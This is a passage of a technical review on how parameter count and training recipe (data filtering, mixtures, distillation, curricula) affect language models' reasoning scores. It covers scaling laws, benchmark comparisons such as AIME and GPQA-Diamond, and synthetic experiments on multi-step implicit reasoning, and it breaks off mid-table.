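# Model size and training quality in reasoning accuracy

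## What is compared when models differ in size or training

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. It predicts each piece from the text so far using numerical weights, called parameters, which are adjusted during training to improve the predictions. Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, so a 3B model has three billion. Larger models usually perform better than smaller ones trained the same way, and for several years developers improved performance mainly by making models larger.

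Size is a poor guide to how well a particular model reasons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compared a 3B model they had built at the Chinese company Sina Weibo with many others on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Their model scored 94.3%, while SmolLM3, another 3B model, scored 41.0%. Because the two models have the same parameter count, the 53-point gap must come mainly from the training recipe, meaning the data, how it was filtered and mixed, and the sequence of training stages. The gap does not show that size is unimportant, because we cannot infer from two 3B models how a 30B model would do with either recipe.

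The subject covers three questions: how reasoning accuracy changes with model size when the training recipe stays the same, how it changes with the recipe when size stays the same, and how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain from a better recipe.

To measure the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in size and little else. Developers often release several sizes together. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared five models from one family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Even within a family, training is only roughly the same. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments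 of words) in its first training stage and the larger one on 5.5 trillion, but the larger one had twice as much later training on long documents.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective parameter size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score. Dividing this by the model's actual parameter count gives its capability density, so a 3B model that performs like a 12B reference model has a density of four. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of reference model and test.

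Many comparisons answer none of the three questions because they change model size and training recipe together. The blog post *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* compares a model with 950 million parameters, which scores 15.5% on AIME, to one with 1.48 billion, which scores 0.6%. The post concedes that this is not quite fair, because only the smaller model had training aimed at reasoning.

### Total and active parameters

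A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers hold many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a routing function sends each token to a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of active parameters it uses for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47B parameters in total and about 13B active.

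*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 23 mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer has 128 experts of about 10 million weights each, plus a shared expert twice that size that handles every token. The router picks six of the 128 for each token. The experts hold 29.8B weights in total, and a single token uses 1.8B of them. Including the rest of the network, the model has 31.75B weights, of which 3.31B are active per token, or 3.75B counting the table that converts tokens into numbers.

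A mixture-of-experts model with 32B total parameters and 3B active ones can be treated as either size, depending on the purpose of the comparison. Active parameters largely determine the computation per token, and total parameters the memory needed to hold the model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that total parameters better predict how many facts a model has stored. The choice can change a size comparison considerably. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Xu and colleagues use for comparison, has 397B total parameters and 17B active ones, so it is about 130 times the size of a 3B dense model by the first count and about six times by the second.

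### The stages of training

Olmo 3 illustrates the usual training sequence well because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. In it, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Mid-training continues the same way on a much smaller selection, here 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, questions with answers, and examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model then trains on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet reliably answer as an assistant would.

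Developers then fine-tune the base model to shape its answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, which not every developer uses, trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, an automatic checker tests the final answer or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base-model stages took about 47 days for the 32B model and everything afterwards took about nine.

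The example answers often come from another, usually stronger, model called the teacher, and training on them is called distillation. Xu and colleagues started from an existing 3B base model and used strong teachers to write several solutions to each problem. Their result is therefore evidence of what a 3B model can achieve with good enough training, but weaker evidence that a developer could have achieved the same result without any large model.

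Models trained for reasoning write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. Longer chains and repeated attempts use more test-time compute, which can raise a score without changing the model's weights. Xu and colleagues had their model write 32 solutions to each problem, extract five key claims from each and try to refute them. They scaled each solution's vote for its answer by the share of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim in five cut the vote to about a third. The AIME score rose from 94.3% to 97.1%, and the score on a harder set of olympiad problems rose from 76.4% to 80.6%.

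McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a similar dependence at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave leading models token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size, and performance on several difficult tests kept rising well past the usual limits. Comparing two models of equal size therefore isolates the effect of training only if both had similar token budgets.

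### What "data quality" covers

Researchers use "training quality" for several operations. Filtering removes unwanted documents, such as garbled pages or spam. Deduplication keeps one copy from each group of near-identical documents. Rewriting uses a language model to restate existing text, for instance as clearer prose, questions and answers, or a textbook chapter. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested all three on web text in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

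The mixture is the share of each kind of text in the training data. To choose it, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the shares, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. For web text, the chosen mixture gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than the raw web does. They also repeated the best pages. In one of their illustrations, they drop the lowest-rated 40% of the text and include the top 5% seven times.

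Worked solutions for fine-tuning can also differ in correctness and in the difficulty of their problems. Xu and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong final answers, code that failed its tests, or evident reasoning errors. For a second round of fine-tuning, they kept only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that their earlier 1.5B model had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

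Most of these operations also reduce the amount of text, so a developer who cleans data usually gives up some quantity for quality. Ettinger and colleagues collected 238 million PDF documents and had 108 million left after extraction, deduplication and several filters.

### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data or computation. The one in widest use is

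$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{N^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *N* is the parameter count and *D* the number of training tokens. Loss measures prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The first term is the error from limited training text, and it shrinks as *D* grows. The second is the error from having a limited number of parameters. *E* is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

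Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced this form after training more than 400 models. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test their conclusions. (They attached *A* and *α* to size and *B* and *β* to data, the reverse of the lettering here.) Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later traced an error in the original fit to a procedure that had stopped too early. From data they reconstructed from the original charts, they estimated

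$$\text{loss} = \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}} + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + 1.8172$$

Under this fit, a 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens has a data term of 0.197 and a size term of 0.357, for a loss of 2.37. Training a 10B model on the same text lowers the size term to 0.160 and the loss to 2.17. Giving the 1B model unlimited text of the same kind instead removes the data term and also brings the loss to 2.17. More text can therefore lower the 1B model's loss by at most about as much as a tenfold increase in size would.

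The near-exact match is partly luck, since the constants are uncertain (the standard error on the 2,085 is about 1,293). The qualifier "of the same kind" matters more. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the law assumes the model sees each piece of text only once. Each set of constants also describes only one kind of text, and Ardalani and colleagues found that cleaning or rewriting the text changes the exponents as well as the coefficients. So the formula works well for the first of the three questions, but it has to be refitted for each recipe before it can be used for the second.

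It also describes how well a model predicts text, not how many mathematics problems it solves, so Xiao and colleagues needed a second fitted curve to relate loss to test scores.

### The tests

Seven tests recur in this field, and four of them are mathematical. MATH is a large collection of high-school competition problems. AIME has two 15-problem sessions a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on a year's set. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a harder contest for high-school students. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, with final answers that a grader can check.

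Two tests require models to write working programs. LiveCodeBench adds new problems from competitive-programming websites over time and records their release dates, which helps evaluators avoid problems that may have been in a model's training data. OJBench contains harder programming-contest problems.

Unlike the other benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *SOD* (2026) reports that experts in the field score about 65% and non-experts 34%, where guessing yields 25%.

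The scores below, in percent, come from Xu and colleagues. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Test | SmolLM3 (3B) | Qwen3.5-4B (4B) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B total) | Factual knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 41.0 | 84.0 | 94.2 | Low |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 | Low |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 28.7 | 48.7 | 78.3 | Low to moderate |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 62.0 | 80.8 | Low to moderate |
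| OJBench | 5.2 | 23.5 | 48.4 | Low to moderate |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.7 | 76.2 | 82.4 | High |

MATH is easier for current reasoning models than the other benchmarks here. The 32B Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2% on MATH and 78.1% on AIME 2025. Among the other mathematics benchmarks, difficulty increases from AIME to HMMT to IMO-AnswerBench. In programming, OJBench is harder than LiveCodeBench. This order is approximate, and four of the ten small models that Xu and colleagues list did worse on HMMT than on IMO-AnswerBench.

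GPQA-Diamond does not belong on the same scale, because much of its difficulty comes from the specialist facts it requires. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14B model, scores 81.9% on it, nearly matching DeepSeek V3.2, but 46.2% on IMO-AnswerBench, 32 points behind DeepSeek V3.2.

### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

If a test is far too hard for two models, both score near zero, and if it is far too easy, both score near 100%. Either way, their percentage scores are close even if their abilities differ widely. A common remedy is to compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about 2.9 and 5% has about −2.9.

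If a larger model leads a smaller one by exactly 1.5 in log-odds on every test, its odds of a right answer are about 4.5 times as high. On an easy test where the small model scores 95%, the large one scores 98.8%, a gap of about 4 percentage points. On a medium test the scores are 50% and 82%, a gap of 32 points, and on a very hard test they are 5% and 19%, a gap of 14. The gap in percentage points therefore grows and then shrinks as the tests get harder, even though the difference in log-odds stays the same.

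The same thing happens with gains from training. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for two generations of 32B Qwen models. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the MATH score rose 15 points, from 80.2% to 95.4%, and the AIME 2025 score rose 57 points, from 13.4% to 70.9%. In log-odds, the gains are 1.6 and 2.8. The newer recipe helped more on the harder test, but by a factor of about 1.7, rather than nearly four as in percentage points.

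Log-odds also have weaknesses. Guessing sets the floor on a multiple-choice test, so SmolLM3's 41.7% on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about 22% after a correction for lucky guesses. Errors in the answer key can put the true ceiling below 100%. Near the ceiling, log-odds exaggerate small differences. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, although on a 30-problem AIME it is less than a third of one problem. Effective parameter size is also unreliable near the ceiling, because the curve linking score to size is nearly flat there and a fraction of a point can separate an effective size of 30B from one of 100B.

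## Theory and synthetic tests of how many parameters reasoning needs

The standard scaling law relates model size to prediction error, but it does not show how many parameters a model needs to reach a conclusion that its training text never stated. To study that, researchers train small models on invented worlds, where they control every fact and know which conclusions follow. Most of these experiments test implicit reasoning, in which the model answers without writing out intermediate steps.

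### A minimum size that depends on the data

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two entities by a relation, such as "Washington DC is the capital of the USA". They began with a set of random rules, each deriving one relation from a chain of two to four others. For example, if A neighbours B and B is located in C, then A is located in C. They then grew the graph one entity at a time, attached new links mostly to entities that already had many, and regularly added the links that the rules implied. They replaced all names with random numbers so that models could not use the names' meanings.

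The models trained on individual facts from the graph. The test used 1,000 links that were missing from the training data but could be inferred from it using the rules. Given the first entity and the relation, the model had to pick the second entity from ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

Wang and colleagues trained models of 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters for up to 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each. A typical graph supplied 100,000 training facts, so each fact came up to about 100 times. Larger models always had lower loss on the training facts, but loss on the held-out links fell with size up to a point and then rose. The largest models had overfitted, meaning they fitted the training facts so closely that they did worse on new ones.

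The right-hand side of the U depends on training for too long, and a large model can match a smaller one if its training stops at the best moment. Wang and colleagues therefore judged each model by its lowest held-out loss during training. They defined the optimal model size as the smallest parameter count whose lowest loss is within a small tolerance of the best loss at any size. Adding parameters beyond this size brings no further gain, and only different data can raise accuracy. Graphs with more facts or more types of relation gave higher accuracy but needed larger models.

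To predict the optimal size from the graph, Wang and colleagues defined its graph search entropy:

$$H(G) = N_e \left(\log_2 \lambda + H^r\right)$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of entities, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities link to which. $\lambda$ measures how many ways a walk along the links can continue at each step. $H^r$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which type of relation the next link will have. Across the artificial graphs, the optimal size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The linear fit explained 85% of the variation and came close to the observed optimal size for FB15K-237, a real graph of 310,116 facts.

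Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, and each has eight outgoing links, two for each of four relation types. A walk has eight equally likely continuations at every step, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the four equally likely relation types add 2 more. That makes 5 bits per entity, or 50,000 bits for the graph. At 124 parameters per bit, the smallest adequate model has about 6.2 million parameters, ignoring any overhead that does not depend on the graph. Doubling the number of entities would raise this to 12.4 million, while doubling the links per entity instead would raise it only to 7.4 million, because it adds one bit per entity.

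The figure of 0.008 is not directly comparable with the 2 bits of stored fact per parameter that Wang and colleagues quote from earlier work, because the two figures count different things. Recording all 80,000 links in the example takes about a million bits, since each link must identify one of 10,000 entities, and storing those bits at 2 per parameter takes about half a million parameters. By this estimate, inference needs about twelve times as many parameters as storage, rather than the 250 times implied by the ratio of the two figures.

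Wang and colleagues also prove that the optimal size must grow in proportion to the entropy, but their assumptions limit what the result means. They assume, for example, that nothing a model learns about one entity helps it with another. This holds for random numbers but not for real names, so they expect natural text to need fewer parameters than the law predicts. To show that a model of the predicted size is enough, they construct a one-layer network that stores a compressed list of likely answers for each entity and looks them up, without chaining facts together. The law may therefore reflect the number of parameters needed to store conclusions in advance more than the number needed to work them out.

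### Longer chains need more layers and much more data

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, varied the number of reasoning steps directly. They invented a world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as instructor and teacher. The training text stated each fact separately and included a sample of questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" They then tested a small GPT-2-style model on other questions about the same world, requiring it to answer immediately.

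The model reached 99.9% accuracy on two-step questions with 20,000 training examples. On three-step questions, it reached 4.9% with 100,000 examples and 94.6% with 200,000. On four-step questions, it reached 6.3% with one million and 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues describe this growth in required training data as exponential. The exact rate is uncertain because the pattern rests on only three chain lengths and they did not look for the fewest examples that would work for two steps.

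Longer questions need more training data mainly because each added relation multiplies the number of possible combinations by 20. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one choice for each of the first two relations in a four-step question, 20,000 examples were enough again. In a smaller world with 250 people, models of up to 774 million parameters, about six times the original size, needed as much data as the original model.

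The number of layers did matter. With enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed, shallower models in the smaller world scored as follows (test accuracy in percent):

| Steps in the question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Depth matters because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes its input through its layers in a fixed order. It cannot look up the teacher of Jennifer's instructor until it has found the instructor, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer. Yao and colleagues checked this in a model that had learned the four-step task. They replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a question with a different intermediate person, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Swapping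 the first person lowered that probability mostly in layer 1, swapping the second lowered it mostly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in the chain depended on deeper layers.

They also proved a lower limit on the number of layers *L* for a chain of *k* steps:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

In this formula, *p* is the numerical precision in bits, *d* is the width of the model's internal state, and *H* is the number of attention heads, which move information between tokens, in each layer. In the proof, the amount of information about the relations that can reach the last few tokens, where the answer forms, is proportional to the product of *L*, *p*, *d* and *H*. For some sets of relations, the number of different functions that a chain can express grows exponentially with its length *k*, so the information needed to specify one of them grows in proportion to *k*.

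The limit is very loose in practice. With GPT-2's width of 768, its 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million steps. The theorem also assumes that the model's attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. It supports the claim that depth must grow in proportion to the chain's length, but the evidence that four steps need four or five layers comes from the experiments.

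Size helps some kinds of inference more than others. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy at combining relations improved steadily as models became wider and deeper, while accuracy at analogies did not. Models with a width of 64 almost never learned analogies, and models with widths of 128 and 256 learned them more often, but analogies became harder to learn at a width of 512.

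Yao and colleagues reduced the data requirement with a curriculum, training a model first on two-step questions, then adding three-step questions and finally four-step ones. The model then needed 100,000 four-step examples instead of two million. Counting the 132,000 easier questions, the curriculum reduced the total about ninefold. Mixing the same questions together from the start gave only modest gains, so the order mattered. Even with the curriculum, the requirement rose from 40,000 three-step examples to 100,000 four-step ones.

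### Exposure to combined facts

The models in that experiment saw many examples of chained questions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some people never appear in such examples. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. For half of the people, the pretraining text included combined statements in several formats, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". For the other half, it included only single facts.

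Without any combined statements, models correctly answered 97% of one-step questions and about 1% of two-step questions, and increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. The best mixture of formats raised two-step accuracy to 76% for people in the first half, on questions that Karmim and colleagues kept out of fine-tuning. For people in the second half, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine formats.

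The 76% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because a sentence about where Marcus Halloway's friend was born already contains the answer to the two-step question, and the model may have stored it. Three-step accuracy stayed near 1%, which is consistent with this explanation, and Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method. Statements that also named the friend, and so supplied the missing link, did not improve accuracy on their own.

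In an earlier experiment, *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a model could use a fact as the second step of a chain only if the fact had appeared as a second step in training. Seeing it alone or as a first step was not enough. This helps explain why models failed in Karmim and colleagues' experiment but got perfect scores in Yao and colleagues'. In the world of 500 people, each usable second-step fact appeared in that role in about ten training questions on average, so the test questions were new combinations of facts that the model had already been trained to combine.

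### Single-pass reasoning in larger models

Models trained on natural text also do poorly at chaining facts in one pass. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3B, 3B and 8B parameters on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Each test problem gave the birth years of three people and matched each of them with another person born in the same year. The models had to say when one of the other three was born. Each problem was seven short sentences long, and guessing among the three years would score 33%.

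Every model answered at least 99% of the one-step version correctly. On the two-step version, the 1.3B and 3B models scored within five percentage points of guessing. The 8B models with a standard transformer design reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text. Even the smallest model had 24 layers, far more than two or three lookup steps should require, so the shortage of layers that limited the tiny models cannot explain this failure. A lack of practice in the training text is a more likely cause, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. The partial success at 8B suggests that size also helps, although one test at three sizes cannot show how much.

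*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared released models with and without written steps. Size mattered more for Qwen-2.5 when it had to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 7B model scored 23.1% and the 32B model 39.9% when limited to 32 tokens. With up to 2,048 tokens to write out their steps, they scored 91.1% and 93.8%. With the longer limit, the larger model's lead in log-odds fell from 0.8 to 0.4 on GSM8K and from 0.8 to about 0.25 on MATH.

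Changing the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems left the benefit of written steps about as large, so memorised answers do not explain it. Direct answers also became less accurate as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed. These results fit the depth argument but cannot isolate the effect of depth, because the 32B model is wider than the 7B model as well as deeper (64 layers against 28). Written steps also give a model more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that this alone could account for the results.

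### Why written steps relax the limit

A model runs all its layers for each token it generates. When it writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, so the next pass can use it from the first layer onwards. A model with 28 layers that writes 200 tokens can therefore carry out up to 5,600 layers of computation in sequence, instead of 28. To answer a four-step question about Jennifer, it can write the name of each person along the chain, so that each step needs only one lookup. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) develops this argument formally for transformers with few layers.

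Written steps also seem to help a model handle longer problems than it trained on. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models on logic puzzles that need up to six rounds of deduction and tested them on puzzles that need up to twelve. With more layers, answering directly became nearly as accurate as writing out the steps when the puzzles contained more statements or had a different structure. For proofs longer than those in training, the models still needed to write their steps.

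The limits on layers and data in the invented worlds therefore apply to reasoning in one pass. They do not set a minimum size for a model that writes a long chain of thought, so the high AIME score of Sina Weibo's 3B model does not contradict them. Single-pass ability still matters, because the model produces each written step in a few passes. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that combines two facts per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in the same length of text. None of these experiments estimates how many parameters a model needs to choose good steps or notice its own mistakes.

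### What invented worlds leave out

Wang and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to ordinary pretraining. When they turned the knowledge graph FB15K-237 into English sentences, the relation between model size and accuracy became noisy, and they fitted their law only to graphs that used random numbers as names. Their models also saw each fact about a hundred times in the same form, whereas a fact on the web may appear once or thousands of times, in many wordings.

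The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of later training. Wang and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining. Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. When they updated all the weights, the model learned two-step answers for the first half of the population but lost the single facts about the second half, where one-step accuracy fell to 1%. They did not try reinforcement learning, which is central to current reasoning models. Allen-Zhu argues that post-training mostly sharpens skills a base model already has, but cites evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can sometimes extend them.

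Real problems can require both facts and inference, and these experiments do not measure how many parameters each needs separately. Wang and colleagues' figure of 124 parameters per bit covers both learning the graph and drawing conclusions from it. Yao and colleagues gave every model all the facts, so their results do not show what happens when a model has too few parameters to both store the facts and reason with them. Their questions also name each relation in order, so the model never has to choose a method, which is much of the difficulty in an olympiad problem.

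## Pretraining experiments that change the text and the model size

Experiments with invented worlds don't show how real text and model size interact. Researchers can test this by training the same range of model sizes on several versions of one body of text and comparing the scaling curves. Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of the same web pages, a suite they named QualityPajama.

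### Twenty-three versions of the same web text

The team started with about three trillion tokens of English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They made 14 versions by filtering the pages. They removed offensive pages, then pages with filler text or stray code, then duplicates, and kept a version after each step. Some versions contained only pages with a certain average sentence length or a certain PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. For the other nine versions, a 7B language model rewrote pages in one of three styles. Rewritten text made up a third, two-thirds or all of each of these versions, and original pages made up the rest.

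The models trained on filtered text ranged from 100 million to 8 billion parameters and used up to 40 billion tokens. Those trained on rewritten text had at most 3 billion parameters and used up to 200 billion tokens. No model trained on the same page more than once.

The team then fitted the standard scaling law separately to each version. The coefficient and exponent of the size term changed, as well as the data term. Some earlier studies had treated better text as equivalent to more text, which would change only the data term.

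A higher exponent makes the error shrink faster as the model or dataset grows, while a higher coefficient raises the error at every scale. Across the filtered versions, the coefficient and exponent tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for the size term and 0.96 for the data term. A filter that improved one therefore usually worsened the other, and stricter filtering did not reliably improve the formula overall.

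The choice of filter matters when a developer divides a computing budget between a larger model and more text. For a budget like that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best model size estimated from the fitted curves differed by up to 14 times between filtered versions of the text, and the best number of tokens differed by up to 13 times.

### Two curves that cross

Two of the versions differ by a single step, exact deduplication, which removed 17% of the data. With unlimited text the data term disappears, and the fitted losses are

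$$\text{with duplicates: } \frac{3212}{N^{0.39}} + 0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{deduplicated: } \frac{2472}{N^{0.34}} + 0.05$$

| Parameters | Loss with duplicates | Loss after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.49 | 2.20 |
| 8B | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 23B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 100B | 0.66 | 0.50 |

A developer who tested both versions at 1B would keep the duplicates, which would be the worse choice for a 100B model. The curves cross at about 23B, nearly three times the size of the largest model in the experiment. Because the published exponents have only two decimal places, the crossing could lie anywhere from about 8B to 50B.

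The crossing also depends heavily on the constants 0.50 and 0.05, which are the loss floors, or the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. If both versions had the same floor, the text with duplicates would give the lower loss at every practical size. Ardalani and colleagues treat a floor below 0.1 as a sign that the fit has failed, and 59% of their 299 pairings of training and test text had one. When they refitted the curves with a method that pulls the floor towards a plausible value, the share fell to 3%. The exponents and coefficients still differed among the datasets, so the finding that text changes them is better supported than any particular crossing.

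Limited text can also reverse the result. With 40 billion tokens, the same fits give a data term of 6.8 for the text with duplicates and 3.5 for the deduplicated text, so deduplication comes out ahead at every model size. Both values are implausibly high, since the standard law gives about 0.3. The published constants show how a crossing can arise, but they are a poor guide to where it happens. The estimate that exact deduplication cuts the computation needed for a given loss about a hundredfold needs the same caution, because the largest run on filtered text used roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations and the team's charts extend the curves to 10³⁵.

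These experiments all measured loss, mostly on general English text, and not reasoning accuracy. When Ardalani and colleagues took models trained on filtered web pages and tested them on mathematical text, most of the fitted constants became unstable. Fitting a more flexible formula suggested that, for mathematics and code, adding general web text can worsen the part of the error that depends on model size.

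### Mathematics scores when only the text changes

A few experiments have measured problem-solving directly, usually at one model size. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) compares 8B models pretrained on different mathematical web text. At 100 billion tokens, the best version of the new dataset gave a score of 40.6% on MATH, 4.8 points above a competing dataset. At 300 billion tokens, the best score was 44.2%, a lead of 9.6 points. These gains are about 0.2 and 0.4 in log-odds. They are real improvements for a change of one ingredient, but the whole change in recipe from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 added 1.6 on the same test.

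The new dataset also improved code scores, apparently because its pages kept their code snippets intact. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) likewise reports higher mathematics scores from training on selected mathematical pages, rewritten versions of those pages and synthetic solutions.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison at Tsinghua University. They took one partly trained 0.6B model and continued its training separately on 39 samples of candidate text, using about 8.4 billion tokens each time and gradually raising the new text's share of the training data to 80%. The model solved 1.2% of MATH problems after training on OpenWebMath and 4.6% after training on SwallowMath-v2, both collections of mathematical text. Averaged over 15 tests of mathematics, code, Chinese and general knowledge, the 39 results ranged only from 32.5% to 34.5%. The choice of text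 mainly affected the skill that the text was about. The mathematics scores are so close to zero that the ranking might change in a stronger model.

The same team isolated the effect of the order in which a model reads its text. Their 2B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the last 960 billion in a second phase. In one run, they shuffled the text of that phase. In another, they sorted the pages within each source by quality score and presented the best ones last, keeping the mixture of sources nearly constant throughout. Both runs used the same model, amount of text and learning-rate schedule.

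Sorting raised the average score on 15 tests from 55.99% to 57.17%. Luo and colleagues estimate from their curve of score against compute that a model trained on shuffled text would have needed about 1.65 times as much compute to match that. They acknowledge that the later text may contain some test questions, which could account for part of the gain.

To check whether the advantage would last, they fine-tuned the shuffled model and a sorted model in the same way. The sorted model had also used a constant learning rate near the end of pretraining and averaged its last six checkpoints. It led on GSM8K by 1.8 points after one course of fine-tuning (68.7% against 66.9%) and by 2.0 points after a longer one (76.1% against 74.1%). This makes it less likely that the sorted model benefited only temporarily from the text it was trained on last, but the test cannot separate the effect of order from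 the effects of the learning rate and the averaging.

### How MobileLLM-R1 chose its text

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 140 million, 360 million and 950 million parameters at Meta, using public data. The blog post *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* compared the AIME score of the largest with that of a 1.48B model.

To choose the mixture, the team selected about 10,000 representative examples from each candidate dataset and grouped them into probe sets for code, mathematics and general knowledge. They then trained models, leaving out one dataset at a time, and measured how much the loss on each probe set rose. Removing FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, raised the loss the most in all three areas. Removing StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised the loss on mathematics as well as on code.

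That last result may not hold for larger training runs. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that remove either code or mathematics from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens while keeping the training budget fixed. Including code left less room for mathematics and reduced the model's mathematical ability. Mathematical text improved competitive programming by up to 37% but reduced scores on reasoning about code by as much as 17%. The two sets of experiments differ in scale and in how they measured ability, so they do not settle how much code to include when training a mathematics model.

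Zhao and colleagues next estimated each example's influence, meaning how much training on it would lower the loss on the probe sets. They computed this from the model's gradients at ten points during training, and gave datasets with a higher average influence a larger share of the mixture. Training on this mixture led to lower loss on MATH, GSM8K and a code test than training on a uniform mixture, although the team had not used those tests to choose the shares.

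In the first two trillion tokens of pretraining, FineWeb-Edu supplied 64% of the text and OpenWebMath 7%. In the next two trillion, the shares were 55% and 23%. OpenWebMath contains only 12.6 billion tokens, so training repeated it about 48 times. Good mathematical text is scarce enough that a recipe with a high share of it must repeat it many times. Mid-training added 200 billion tokens, for a total of 4.2 trillion. Qwen3, the model family the team mainly compared its model with, was trained on 36 trillion.

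### How much of the gap comes from pretraining

Zhao and colleagues averaged AIME 2024 scores over 64 runs. Their released 950M model, MobileLLM-R1, scored 15.5%, while two larger models trained on public data, OLMo-2 (1.48B) and SmolLM-2 (1.71B), scored 0.6% and 0.3%. But of the three, only MobileLLM-R1 was fine-tuned for reasoning, on 6.2 million worked solutions.

They also ran a fairer comparison, in which all three models received the same reasoning fine-tuning for one pass through the data. The scores on MATH, in percent, were:

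| Model | Parameters | Base model | After the same fine-tuning | As released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 | 0.95B | 26.8 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.48B | 5.2 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
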